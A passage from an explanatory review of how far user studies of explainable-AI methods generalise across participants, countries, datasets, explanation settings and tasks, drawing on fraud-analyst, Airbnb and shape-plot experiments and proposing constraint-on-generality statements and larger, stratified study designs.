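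The table doesn't include lay people with a lot at stake, such as applicants who have just been refused a loan. They may examine an explanation more carefully than crowd workers do if stakes matter most, or accept it just as readily if knowledge matters most. A lender can't tell from the survey which is more likely. The survey also concerns what people do with advice, which may not follow from how well they understand an explanation.

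Groups also differ in what they want from systems that analyse data through conversation. In the studies Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, domain experts and analysts wanted to know which statistical methods the system had used, while crowd workers were content with evidence for the recommendation. This is again a difference in preference, and crowd workers who don't ask about the method might still understand it well if the system described it.

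Ziadeh and Knoche cite *Task Supportive and Personalized Human-Large Language Model Interaction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) as direct support for their view, saying that it compared domain experts with crowd workers. The study actually compared eight college students with eight crowd workers aged 18 to 25, who had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one. Both groups used a version of ChatGPT with added features, such as suggested prompts, for tasks they chose themselves. Neither group consisted of domain experts, and there was no prediction model for them to understand.

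The groups behaved differently. On short tasks, the students wrote about six prompts each and took about one from the suggestions, while the crowd workers submitted an average of 12.5 prompts, all of them suggestions. Some crowd workers entered topics as vague as "JK", which the system turned into a conversation about J. K. Rowling. But only six of the 16 participants completed the tasks they had planned, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The experiment gives some support to Ziadeh and Knoche's concern that crowd workers put in less effort than other people, but none to the claim that domain expertise explains conflicting results.

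That claim may still be right. But only twelve of the papers in the survey tested the domain experts the system was meant for, so most of the research can't show how such experts would respond. Comparing studies that used different models and tasks also can't replace an experiment that gives experts and lay people the same two explanations and the same questions.

### Which countries do participants come from?

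Participants' countries vary even less than their expertise. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022 to see how many had tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. About 12% of the world's population lives in these countries.

Peters and Carman could not find the participants' country or region in 99 of the 206 studies (48.1%). Of the other 107, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD samples, 11 had mixed samples and 9 had only non-WEIRD samples. The United States appeared in 53 studies, China in 5 and India in 4. The share of all 206 studies with only WEIRD participants is therefore between 42%, if none of the unreported samples were purely WEIRD, and 90%, if all of them were.

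Recruiting online doesn't necessarily make a sample more international. Sixty of the studies used Mechanical Turk, and Peters and Carman cite an estimate that 80% of its workers come from the United States. They searched only for papers in English, so they may have missed studies in China and elsewhere. They also used country as a substitute for culture, which ignores differences within a country and people who have lived in several.

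In 193 papers (93.7%), Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers were aware that cultural differences could limit their results. Using much the same rule as in their 2023 review, they found that 75 of the 107 papers that named a country or region drew a broad conclusion about users or people in general. Of those 75, 63 had tested only WEIRD participants. Papers with broad conclusions did not have significantly more diverse samples than the others.

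Peters and Carman call such conclusions hasty. They accept that a result from Americans may well hold for Indians, and that researchers may have had good reasons to think so, but they object that the papers don't give those reasons. They argue that if researchers had considered culture and decided it was irrelevant, some trace of this should appear in the text.

By Druckman and Kam's standard, though, not discussing culture is a serious omission only if there is reason to think culture changes how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman try to give such a reason.

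### Internal and external explanations

Their argument starts from how people explain each other's behaviour. Internal explanations refer to something in the person, such as beliefs, desires or character, while external ones refer to circumstances, such as social roles, rules or economic pressure. Someone might say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind (internal) or because it is her job (external). In a series of psychological studies, participants from the United States leaned towards internal explanations, and participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China leaned towards external ones. Psychologists often link this to the difference between individualist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as independent of others, and collectivist cultures, where they tend to see themselves as more closely connected to others.

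Peters and Carman observe that most AI explanations describe something inside the model, and they count 183 of the 206 studies (88.8%) as testing such explanations. Some explanations use mental language, as when a learning app tells a student that it "thinks" an exercise matches her level. Only seven studies tested explanations that cite the external factors people in collectivist cultures often mention, such as social rules or context. If people want AI explanations to resemble their explanations of human behaviour, the usual designs may suit Americans better than Koreans.

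There is a good deal of evidence for the first part of the argument. As Peters and Carman acknowledge, it is much less certain that what holds for explanations of people's behaviour also holds for explanations of models. None of the 206 studies tested whether people respond differently to internal and external explanations of an AI system. A Korean applicant might prefer to explain a robbery by the robber's circumstances and still want to know which numbers went into her credit score.

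It is also unclear what counts as internal when a model makes the decision. Peters and Carman count feature attributions as internal because they show what determined the model's output. But suppose a waterfall plot shows that the applicant's debt lowered her score. The weight the model puts on debt is inside the model, but the debt itself is a fact about the applicant's situation. "The model refused because she owed 20,000" resembles "the man robbed the bank because he was poor", since both refer to circumstances the decision-maker faced. On that reading, a common type of AI explanation is already partly external, and the research on human behaviour doesn't clearly predict who will like it.

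Some of the external alternatives that Peters and Carman propose differ from the original explanations mainly in wording. In one original, a program "knows" what a shape is because it "realizes" certain factors. In the alternative, it classifies the shape because that is its task when someone presents it with those factors. Both versions give the same factors, so people who read either one carefully would have the same information about the model. If people in two countries preferred different versions, a designer would learn something about phrasing.

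### From preference to comprehension

A difference in preference, even if confirmed, would not show that people understand the explanations differently. Koreans might prefer an explanation with more context and Americans one with less, yet both groups might answer more questions correctly with the same version. Gaissmaier and colleagues' experiment with health graphics showed that people can be more attracted to the format they understand less well.

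Still, culture could affect comprehension. Peters and Carman cite anthropological and linguistic work suggesting that some languages lack close equivalents of "think" or "belief". An explanation that says what a model "thinks" might then be harder to understand in translation, as well as less appealing. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Japanese participants remembered more of the contextual information on websites than Americans did, and found it faster. This difference in performance might carry over to a crowded page of explanations, where the reader has to notice a baseline or a note about units at the edge of a chart.

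Differences in schooling could matter at least as much. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's national samples in Germany and the United States had almost the same average graph-literacy score, but both countries are WEIRD, so the similarity doesn't help much in predicting scores in India or Nigeria. If people in another country have had less practice with line graphs, they may find a shape plot harder to read whatever their culture. A researcher who compared only average scores between countries could easily mistake a difference in schooling for a cultural one.

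To test this directly, researchers could show people in at least two countries the same two explanations, one internal and one external, with the same facts about the model in both. They would then ask questions with correct answers, and ask separately which explanation people preferred. Suppose Americans answered 75% of the questions correctly with the internal version and 70% with the external one, while Koreans answered 65% and 60%. Koreans would score ten points lower on both, perhaps because of the translation, but both groups would do better with the internal version. If Koreans instead scored 65% and 75%, they would do better with the external version, as one would expect if Peters and Carman's argument applied to comprehension.

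Even a reversal would not show that individualism or collectivism was responsible, because two countries differ in many other ways. Peters and Carman recommend asking each participant about nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and individualist or collectivist attitudes, and testing which best predicts the responses. If collectivist attitudes predicted better comprehension of external explanations within each country as well as between them, the argument that these attitudes were responsible would be much stronger. If home language predicted comprehension better, the lender could start by improving the translation.

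## How do dataset, configuration and task limit the claim?

Even a study that recruits the right people tests them with one dataset, one version of an explanation and one task. Changing any of these can change the conclusion, even with the same participants. Two experiments on fraud detection illustrate this, because the same three people took part in both.

### The same analysts, two conclusions

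The participants were professional fraud analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. A model gives every purchase a risk score. The retailer's system approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and the analysts decide the cases in between.

*How can I choose an explainer* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had the analysts judge such cases in three stages. They first saw only the purchase details, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. The explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, in green or red. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but made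 it more like the analysts' normal work.

| | First experiment (2021) | Second experiment (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The retailer's purchases from late 2019 | The same source, but purchases new to each analyst |
| Share of frauds | 50%, which the researchers chose | 15%, the actual rate |
| Task | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Money lost through wrong decisions |
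| Purchases per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each type | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |

The analysts' accuracy was very different:

| What analysts saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% |
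| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% |

In the first experiment, the score lowered accuracy by 11 points and the explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. In the second, the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points and the explanations made no significant difference. But the results differ more in the effect of the score than in the effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in the first experiment, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations improved accuracy.

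The different shares of fraud explain part of the contrast. If s is the share of frauds, then

accuracy = s × (share of frauds caught) + (1 − s) × (share of legitimate purchases approved).

Suppose only 15% of the purchases in the first experiment had been frauds, and the analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and approved the same share of legitimate purchases. Their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with the explanations. Accuracy would then have been higher with explanations than with the details alone, rather than lower, even though the analysts would have judged both kinds of purchase just as well as before.

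These recalculated figures are close to the results of the second experiment except in the condition with the score alone, where accuracy was 82% instead of 72%. Chance may explain some of this gap, because the first experiment had only 200 purchases in that condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud may have done worse when half the purchases were frauds. But that expectation would also have affected the stage without the score, so it can't by itself explain why analysts did worse with the score.

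Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

They assumed that a legitimate customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one, so approving a legitimate purchase of $100 earns $400. Declining it costs $80 on average, because half of such customers pay another way and only a tenth leave for good. Approving a fraud of $100 costs $300. If frauds and legitimate purchases have the same average value, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts lost 9.5% with the details alone and 8.9% with the score, which was not a significant difference. The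 score had mainly helped them decline fewer legitimate purchases, a mistake that costs less than approving fraud. With LIME they had the highest accuracy but also the highest loss, 11.6%, which was not significantly different from the loss with the score alone.

The score made analysts faster in both experiments. In the second, they averaged 79 seconds per purchase with the details only and 51 with the score, but these times include ten minutes for every purchase they passed to a senior analyst. They passed on 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it, and that difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations slowed them down significantly. Explanations made of random features led to similar decisions, even though the analysts had less confidence in them.

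The two experiments can't show which of the other changes mattered, because the researchers made them all at once. Both experiments presented the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons within each one. Every purchase came from the range where the model was uncertain, so the results may not apply to clearer cases.

### Changing the subject or the data

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) deliberately varied the subject matter across six experiments with 100 online workers each. Participants saw a set of if-then rules and checked whether a recommendation followed from them. The rules recommended food for aliens in three experiments and medicine for aliens in the other three. The researchers chose aliens so that participants could not rely on what they knew about people.

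Longer and more complicated rules took more time in both versions. Each additional line added about 3.8 seconds with food and 3.3 with medicine. Each new concept that the rules defined, such as treating coughing as a sign of windy weather, added 8.4 seconds with food but only 4.6 with medicine. Most changes had little effect on accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues fairly conclude that the trends were consistent, but the sizes of the effects were not always similar.

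This is good evidence that replacing food with medicine matters little when everything else stays the same. The researchers gave both versions the same logical structure and made the drug names easy to connect with the illnesses. Real medical data would probably differ from food data in the number of features, how they interact and how much people already know about them. The experiments also give little evidence about people who find such rules difficult, because each analysis left out 12 to 30 of its 100 participants, nearly all for failing practice questions.

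In *Are Explanations Helpful*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared two more realistic topics. 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and 561 predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first topic. Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Some also saw one of four kinds of explanation: feature importance, feature contributions, similar cases or counterfactuals.

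The researchers tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. The results differed considerably depending on what people were predicting. For crimes, feature contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations did, but for trees, many of the explanations met none. Studying crime alone could therefore have led the researchers to recommend feature contributions too widely.

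Familiarity is a plausible reason, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the smaller tree experiment was somewhat less likely to detect an effect. Ford and Keane's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar digits is better evidence about familiarity, because the same people saw both.

Even a small change to one dataset can matter. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested 796 online workers with models that predict Airbnb rental prices. Participants saw a bar chart of feature attributions for each of two models and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York rentals and the other on Los Angeles rentals. The researchers tested both on New York rentals, so the New York model was the right answer.

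The bars showed SHAP values, the weights from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso regression), or random numbers as a placebo. Half of the conditions used 19 numerical features. The others used the same rentals and added eight features, most of which coded categories as zeros and ones. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Explanation | 19 features | With eight more |
|---|---|---|
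| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The ranking reverses, as Dinu and colleagues conclude, but the three real explanations were nearly tied with 19 features, so SHAP's advantage with the larger set is the clearer result.

The random numbers contained no information about the models, yet people who saw them chose correctly 60% of the time with the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people chose the model with the smaller prediction error on the example they saw. That rule gives the right answer for six of the ten examples with the larger set and five of the ten with the smaller one. SHAP's 69.5% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The examples also differed more in difficulty than the participants did in ability, so ten other rentals could have produced noticeably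 different scores.

With some methods, changing the data changes the explanation. Concept-based explanations describe an image classifier in terms of things people recognize, such as beds or trees. Researchers create them by running the classifier on a separate set of labelled photographs, called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same classifier with two probe datasets. The explanation of how it recognized hockey arenas used features such as grandstands and ice rinks with one dataset, but toys and roads with the other. The researchers also labelled 123 of the network's units with both datasets, and 60 received very different labels.

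This finding is about explanations, not about how people read them. But it means that the results of a user study of a classifier's explanation may depend on what one probe dataset happens to contain. People might easily understand the ice-rink explanation because it matches what they expect, and have trouble with the other explanation of the same model.

### Datasets as a sample

Researchers usually treat participants as a sample from a larger population and the dataset as a fixed part of the experiment. If the conclusion is about explanations in general, the dataset is also part of a sample, and that sample often contains only one dataset.

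In an invented example, a researcher compares a bar chart with a text on four datasets. The scores are what an unlimited number of participants would average:

| Dataset | Bar chart | Text | Bar chart's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 78% | 66% | +12 |
| House prices | 70% | 68% | +2 |
| Bicycle rentals | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Diabetes risk | 64% | 70% | −6 |
| Average | 71% | 69% | +2 |

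A researcher who tests only loans will probably find an advantage of about 12 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, 1,000 participants give a margin of error of about 3 points, and 10,000 give a margin of about 1. Both are good estimates for loans but not for explanations in general.

The problem is that the observed advantage has three parts:

observed advantage = average advantage over all datasets + this dataset's deviation from the average + chance.

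Adding participants reduces random error but not the effect of the choice of dataset. One feature may dominate the loan model, making its bar easy to pick out, while several features may matter about equally in the diabetes model. A researcher who tests only the loan data can't tell whether bar charts are better in general or just suit that dataset.

If the researcher divides N people equally between the two explanations and among D datasets, the standard error of the average advantage is

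√(τ²/D + 4σ²/N).

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and τ is the standard deviation of the advantage from one dataset to another, about 7.5 points in the table. With one dataset and 10,000 people, the standard error is 7.5 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of dataset. With ten datasets and 200 people, it is 4.3 points. The smaller study would better support a general claim, even though it would provide much less information about loans.

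The formula assumes that the researcher draws the datasets at random from those the claim covers. Researchers rarely do this, because they tend to use datasets that are public, small and easy to explain. For example, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) used the Boston house prices dataset, as did Abdul and colleagues and Collaris and colleagues. Agreement among these studies would be weak evidence that their results hold for data on loans or diseases.

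Most adults also have opinions about house prices. In a trial run, participants interpreted the explanations using what they knew about matters such as crime instead of reading the charts, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5. This makes it harder to answer without reading the chart, but it also prevents participants from using the knowledge they would bring to a real explanation.

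None of this is a problem if the claim is as narrow as the data. The online retailer doesn't need ten datasets to learn how its own analysts judge its own purchases. But a lender who wants to apply the experiment's results to explaining loan refusals needs some reason to think that loans resemble online purchases in relevant ways.

### The settings of an explanation

An explanation also has a configuration, the settings that determine what it looks like. A study of "SHAP" or "GAMs" tests only one or a few configurations.

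Researchers have varied the number of features more often than any other setting, and its effect depends on what people have to do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted a model's output better when it had two features instead of eight. Dinu and colleagues varied the number of bars from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that this affected people's ability to choose the more accurate model. Their participants did not have to add the bars up, so extra bars may have mattered less.

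Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 125 online workers on concept-based explanations. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and software added up the scores of those concepts for each of four classes. Participants recognized 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, and their time rose from 17 to 46 seconds. But the class with the highest total matched the classifier's prediction in 64.8% of cases with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32, so the recognition errors hardly affected this measure.

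Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Their results on recognition, time and people's preferences support a short list, but their results on predicting the model don't favour any of the lengths tested. The study also didn't test how well people would add up 32 scores themselves, because the software did it for them.

Smoothness raises a similar problem for shape plots. A researcher can fit a smooth GAM or a stepped one to the same loan data. Kruschel and colleagues' formula, based on ratings of curves without labels or context, predicts a load of 2.7 for a curve with one kink and 5.3 for a curve with twelve. The smooth and stepped curves also describe different models. In the stepped one, a little more debt might raise the score at one point, so the correct answer to "does more debt always lower the score?" could differ between the plots. A good result with the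 smooth version doesn't show that people would understand the stepped one.

The type of chart can change what a comparison of methods means. Jesus et al. and Dinu et al. each drew the output of all their methods in the same style, to compare the information rather than the design. Kaufman et al. compared LIME and SHAP in their usual displays, which differ in both layout and numbers. A better result for SHAP could therefore mean that its numbers were more useful or that its display was easier to read. Participants in Jalali et al.'s study complained that the scale of SHAP's bars changed between plots, so small contributions could look large. A fixed scale might help them without changing the SHAP values.

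Explanation methods also have settings that the people who read the explanations never see. In the first fraud experiment, LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, while SHAP's used 89. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations. The analysts rated LIME as less helpful for deciding quickly, perhaps because its explanations were so similar. With another dataset or different settings, LIME's explanations might be more varied and the ratings different.

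### Clear cases and close calls

The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of chart. A lender's model might refuse one applicant with a 5% chance of repaying and another with a 49% chance. The second case is much closer to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one class to another. Its explanation is often less clear-cut, because some features push strongly towards approval and others almost as strongly towards refusal.

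Jalali and colleagues tested whether this makes explanations harder to understand. They recruited people with experience in machine learning or data science, of whom 24 used LIME and 22 used SHAP. Participants studied explanations of three apartments that a model had classified as low-priced. They then answered four questions about how features affected the prediction for each of two new apartments, one far from the boundary and one near it. Correct answers earned points and wrong answers lost them. The average scores were:

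| | Far from the boundary | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.0 |

SHAP's score fell significantly near the boundary, while LIME's didn't change significantly. Researchers who tested only the apartment far from the boundary would have concluded that people understood SHAP better, but with only the near one they would have found little difference between the two methods.

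It is less certain that the distance from the boundary caused the drop. There was only one apartment at each distance, so any other difference between the two could be responsible. Participants also always answered questions about the far apartment first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the score for the near one. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 people which apartment was harder. Fifteen chose the far one, and some of them seemed to have become used to the charts by the time they reached the near one. Yet none of the 15 answered the questions about the near apartment correctly, so their sense of improvement was misleading.

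This matters to a lender because the applicants most likely to ask for an explanation may not be typical. People who narrowly missed approval have more reason to study a waterfall plot than people who were far from it. A test that uses clear refusals might overestimate how well the plot works for the people who use it most.

### What participants have to do

The two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues are unusually good evidence about the effect of the task, because they used the same 24 photographs of meals and nearly the same explanations. People preferred one explanation when predicting the AI's answer and another when judging the fat content themselves, and the choice of meals can't account for that difference.

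In a third study, Buçinca and colleagues had people make the real decision while thinking aloud. Talking seemed to make participants put in more effort, so a study's method can change people's behaviour even when they make the real decision.

A task can also measure less than its name suggests. Dinu and colleagues say in a footnote that they really measured only whether a novice can infer from ranked feature importances which of two models is more accurate, and they chose not to call this a measure of interpretability. This skill helps someone choosing between models, but a declined loan applicant isn't making that choice. She wants to know why the lender refused her and what she could change, and a chart could show her both without revealing how accurate the model is.

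Proxy tasks don't always make explanations look better than they are. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a proxy task on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text from popular explanation methods thought it was helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions. This is a reason to be careful with these methods, though it doesn't show that experienced conference organizers would make the same mistakes.

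Whether a task is a proxy depends on who will use the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that people rarely have to predict a model's output in practice. This is true of the fraud analysts, who can see the score and have to decide whether the purchase is genuine. But a declined applicant who wonders whether paying off some debt would get her approved does need to predict the output. Counterfactual simulation is close to her real task, while judging whether a stranger will repay a loan would be artificial for her.

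### Carrying an explanation to another model

Researchers also use "transfer" to mean that a person applies what she learned from one explanation to another model. For example, she might learn from an explanation of one lender's loan model that debt matters most and assume, perhaps wrongly, that the same is true of a second lender's model. By contrast, the finding that waterfall plots help people understand a loan model transfers if the plots also help people understand a diabetes model, even if each person sees only one of the models.

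Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, designed explanations to help with this second kind of transfer. They start with a linear explanation of one model, where each feature has a weight, and then show how to change the weights for a related model. In general, the new weights are

w_new = A × w_old + b,

where w is the list of weights, A is a table of numbers that rescales or combines them and b is a list of amounts to add. The method looks for a version with few changes, so that people have less to remember.

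In an invented example, a model of heart disease gives body mass index a weight of 3 and chest pain a weight of 5, while a model of diabetes gives them weights of 3 and 1. A person who knows the first model can learn the second as "the same, except that chest pain counts a fifth as much". This requires only scaling, so b is zero. For models of small and large houses, the explanation could instead add an amount to the weight for floor area. When the models use different features, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other, A has to combine several weights.

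The study tested changes in task and in features, using models of health risk and air pollution. Participants who saw the explanations designed for transfer understood the second model better, and were better at saying how the two models were related, than those who saw an explanation of only one model or a separate explanation of each. These participants also reported a higher cognitive load.

The result suggests that people can carry knowledge between related models if someone shows them what changes, but it doesn't show that results about explanations carry over between subjects. Whether this method would help with two lenders' models also depends on whether the finding transfers.

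### From plots to written reasoning

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can write out steps before giving an answer. A lender could use one to assess a loan application and give the applicant those steps as the explanation. Studies of plots provide little basis for predicting how many people would understand such an explanation. The applicant wouldn't need to read an axis or add up curves, but she might have to follow a long argument and notice a missing step.

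Some mistakes people make with plots are still worth testing for with written reasoning, because they don't require a graph. People might feel they understand the reasoning when they don't, or draw conclusions it doesn't support.

Someone who correctly reads and combines a GAM's shape plots can work out the model's prediction. But a person could understand every sentence of a language model's written reasoning and still be wrong about what the model would do next, because the reasoning is another output of the model and may leave out something that affected the answer.

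A study would therefore need to test separately whether people understand the written steps and whether they can predict the model's decisions. Suppose the steps say that the applicant's debt was too high. Participants could first answer questions about the text and then predict whether the model would approve the same applicant with half the debt. The researcher would run the model on the changed application to find the correct answer. If participants understand the text but predict the model's decisions badly, simpler wording probably won't help, because the text may be a poor guide to the model.

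A language model can produce a different text for every application, and sometimes for the same application on a second run. If every participant reads the same text about one refused loan, even a study with a thousand participants will only show how well people understand that text, not the model's written reasoning in general.

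## How can a study support a wider claim?

The easiest improvement is to state whom a result covers and why. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper in psychology include a statement of constraints on generality. In this statement, researchers name their target population and give a reason, based on evidence or theory, to think the sample represents it. They do the same for the materials and procedures, and say whether the result might depend on when the study took place. A methods section already reports where the participants came from, such as a university's study pool, but researchers rarely want to limit their conclusions to that pool.

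For a study of shape plots, part of the statement might be: "We expect the plot's advantage to hold for adults who can read a line graph. We don't know whether it holds for people who can't, or for curves with more than three kinks."

Simons and colleagues want authors to mention any limit that experts would consider important, even if nobody has tested it, but they don't expect a list of every conceivable limit. For everything else, authors can add a standard sentence saying that they have "no reason to believe that the results depend on other characteristics". In a study of plots, that sentence shouldn't cover graph literacy, because there are obvious reasons to think it matters.

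Journals tend to reward broad claims, so a single author who admits limits may be at a disadvantage. Simons and colleagues therefore want journals to require every author to include the statement. The statement also protects authors, because if the result fails to repeat with different people, the failure may show a limit of the finding instead of discrediting it. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that it is often impossible to settle afterwards whether a repeat was close enough to the original to count. *Guidelines and Examples for Writing an Effective Constraints on Generality Section*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, asks authors to discuss how their participants' characteristics might affect the result.

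Peters and Carman propose three principles for user studies of explanations. Researchers should justify their sample size, if possible with a power analysis, which estimates how many participants are needed for a good chance of detecting an effect. They should report participants' relevant background, such as experience with AI, and justify which characteristics they control for. They should check the scope of their claims, using a constraint statement and a checklist of reminders about qualifiers and the past tense.

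A justified sample size doesn't make a sample representative, though. By the earlier calculation, 196 people are enough to detect a 10-point difference between a plot and a text. A study of 200 students would satisfy the first principle but provide little evidence about anyone else.

### Can careful wording become a ritual?

Peters and Carman illustrate their advice by rewriting seven published claims. In one, they change "human users tend to favor" certain explanations to "human users tended to favor" them. In another, a system that improves "human understanding" becomes one that improved "many people's understanding". The rewritten claims rest on the same data, so if every journal enforced the checklist, the share of papers with unrestricted conclusions could fall from 68% to zero without researchers testing any more participants.

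Wording that limits a finding to the study's participants can also leave readers without the help they need. A lender who reads that participants "preferred" waterfall plots still has to decide what to show applicants. Somebody has to extrapolate from the participants to the applicants, and the researchers probably know better than the lender when that is safe.

This is a good objection to relying on tense and qualifiers, but it is still better to describe the participants accurately than to make an unsupported claim about people in general. Peters and Carman also want authors to justify the scope of their claims, which takes more thought than changing the wording. A constraint statement is most useful when it could turn out to be wrong, such as "we expect the plot's advantage to disappear among people who score below 8 on the Graph Literacy Scale".

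### Strengthening a study of 200 students

In a hypothetical study, 200 students at one university who have passed a graph quiz answer questions about a loan model. Half see shape plots and half see a text with the same information. The plot group averages 90% and the text group 75%. If the standard deviation of individual scores is 25 points, the 15-point advantage has a margin of error of about 7 points. As run, the study supports the claim that students at this university who can pass a graph quiz understand these plots of one loan model better than this text.

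**Authors can name the target population and the claim.** Suppose the target is the adult public and the claim is that they understand the plots better than the text. Writing this down takes little effort, though the authors may have to give up a headline. It doesn't strengthen the evidence, but it lets them say what is missing. If 45% of the public are strong graph readers, as in the earlier example, they can claim that the plots would be better for the public on average unless weak graph readers, whom they did not test, score more than 12 points higher with the text.

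**Measuring graph literacy without removing low scorers.** The researcher gives everyone the 13-question test and checks for carelessness separately. The test takes nine minutes per person, or 30 hours in total. If 10% of the students are weak graph readers, the sample includes only 20 of them, ten for each format. Suppose they score 40% with the plots and 60% with the text. This 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The researcher can now claim, "Students at this university understand the plots better on average, by about 11.5 points. Weak graph readers may understand the text better, but we tested too few to be sure."

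A researcher can **recruit by literacy group**, for example 100 weak and 100 strong graph readers. If each group is split evenly between the plots and the text, the margin of error within each group is about 10 points. This is enough to support a claim about both groups: "Among students at this university, strong graph readers understand the plots better and weak ones understand the text better." But finding 100 weak readers requires 150 hours of testing about 1,000 students. The overall average is also no longer meaningful, because the researcher chose the proportion of weak and strong readers.

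**Use several datasets and configurations.** The researcher now draws ten datasets from a list of suitable ones, and picks the number of features and the smoothness of the curves at random for each. A statistical model then describes the plot's advantage as

advantage = β + γ × s + u,

where s is 1 for strong readers and 0 for weak ones. In this example, β is −20, the plot's average advantage for weak readers, and γ is 35, the amount by which strong readers benefit more. The last term, u, is the deviation of a particular dataset and its settings from the average. Treating u as a random effect means estimating how much these deviations vary and allowing for that in the uncertainty about β and γ.

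If u has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, as in the earlier example with four datasets, the standard error within each literacy group rises only from 5 to 5.5 points. The claim becomes that, for datasets and settings like those sampled, strong graph readers at this university understand the plots better on average, while weak graph readers understand the text better. The main extra work is preparing ten models, ten texts and ten sets of questions.

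The average still doesn't guarantee the result for any particular lender. Even if the average advantage for strong readers were exactly 15 points, the advantage in individual datasets would range from about 0 to 30 points across 95% of them. Measuring this spread well takes more data. With 20 students per dataset, chance alone gives each dataset's estimated advantage a standard error of about 11 points. If every student worked through four datasets, the standard error would fall to about 5.6 points, but the sessions would be four times as long.

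Researchers can reweight a study's results to match the public if they have scores on the same graph test from a good sample of the public. As in the earlier example, the reweighted results put the plot 4.25 points behind the text on average, here with a margin of error of about 8 points. This supports the claim that if weak and strong graph readers in the public respond like those in the study, the text may be slightly better for the public on average, but this is uncertain.

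So the results are clear for each group but not for the overall ranking. A study would need at least 25 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.25-point difference, even with an unlimited number of students. A lender might do better to offer applicants both formats.

**A second study can repeat the key comparison in another population.** The reweighted claim relies on the assumption that weak graph readers in the public respond like weak graph readers at a university. A study of adults from the public could test this. Finding 100 strong and 100 weak readers would require testing about 220 people, compared with 1,000 at a university, because weak readers are more common outside universities. If the pattern holds, the claim becomes: "Among students and the adults we could recruit, strong graph readers understand the plots better and weak graph readers understand the text better, for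 datasets and settings like ours."

Comparing 100 weak readers from each population would detect a 15-point difference in the plot's advantage only a little over half the time, so a non-significant difference would not prove that the two groups respond alike. But the adults' results are useful even without the students', so a researcher who can afford only one large sample should probably recruit adults and use students to pilot the questions.

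### Can a cognitive model replace participants?

Recruiting weak graph readers is expensive, so simulating them is attractive. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a model, *CoAX*, of how people use feature importance and feature attributions. They first had 20 university students think aloud while predicting an AI model's output. Some students focused on the most important features and recalled earlier cases with similar values. Others added up the contributions on each side. CoAX turns these strategies into formulas with adjustable settings, such as how readily a person forgets earlier cases.

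Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 Prolific workers, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension screening. Participants saw five features from data on wine, forests or incomes. For each participant's session of 18 answers, the researchers chose the strategy and settings that best fitted the answers. They used the fitted settings to simulate new participants. Across the groups, the simulated participants' average scores correlated with those of the real participants at 0.988.

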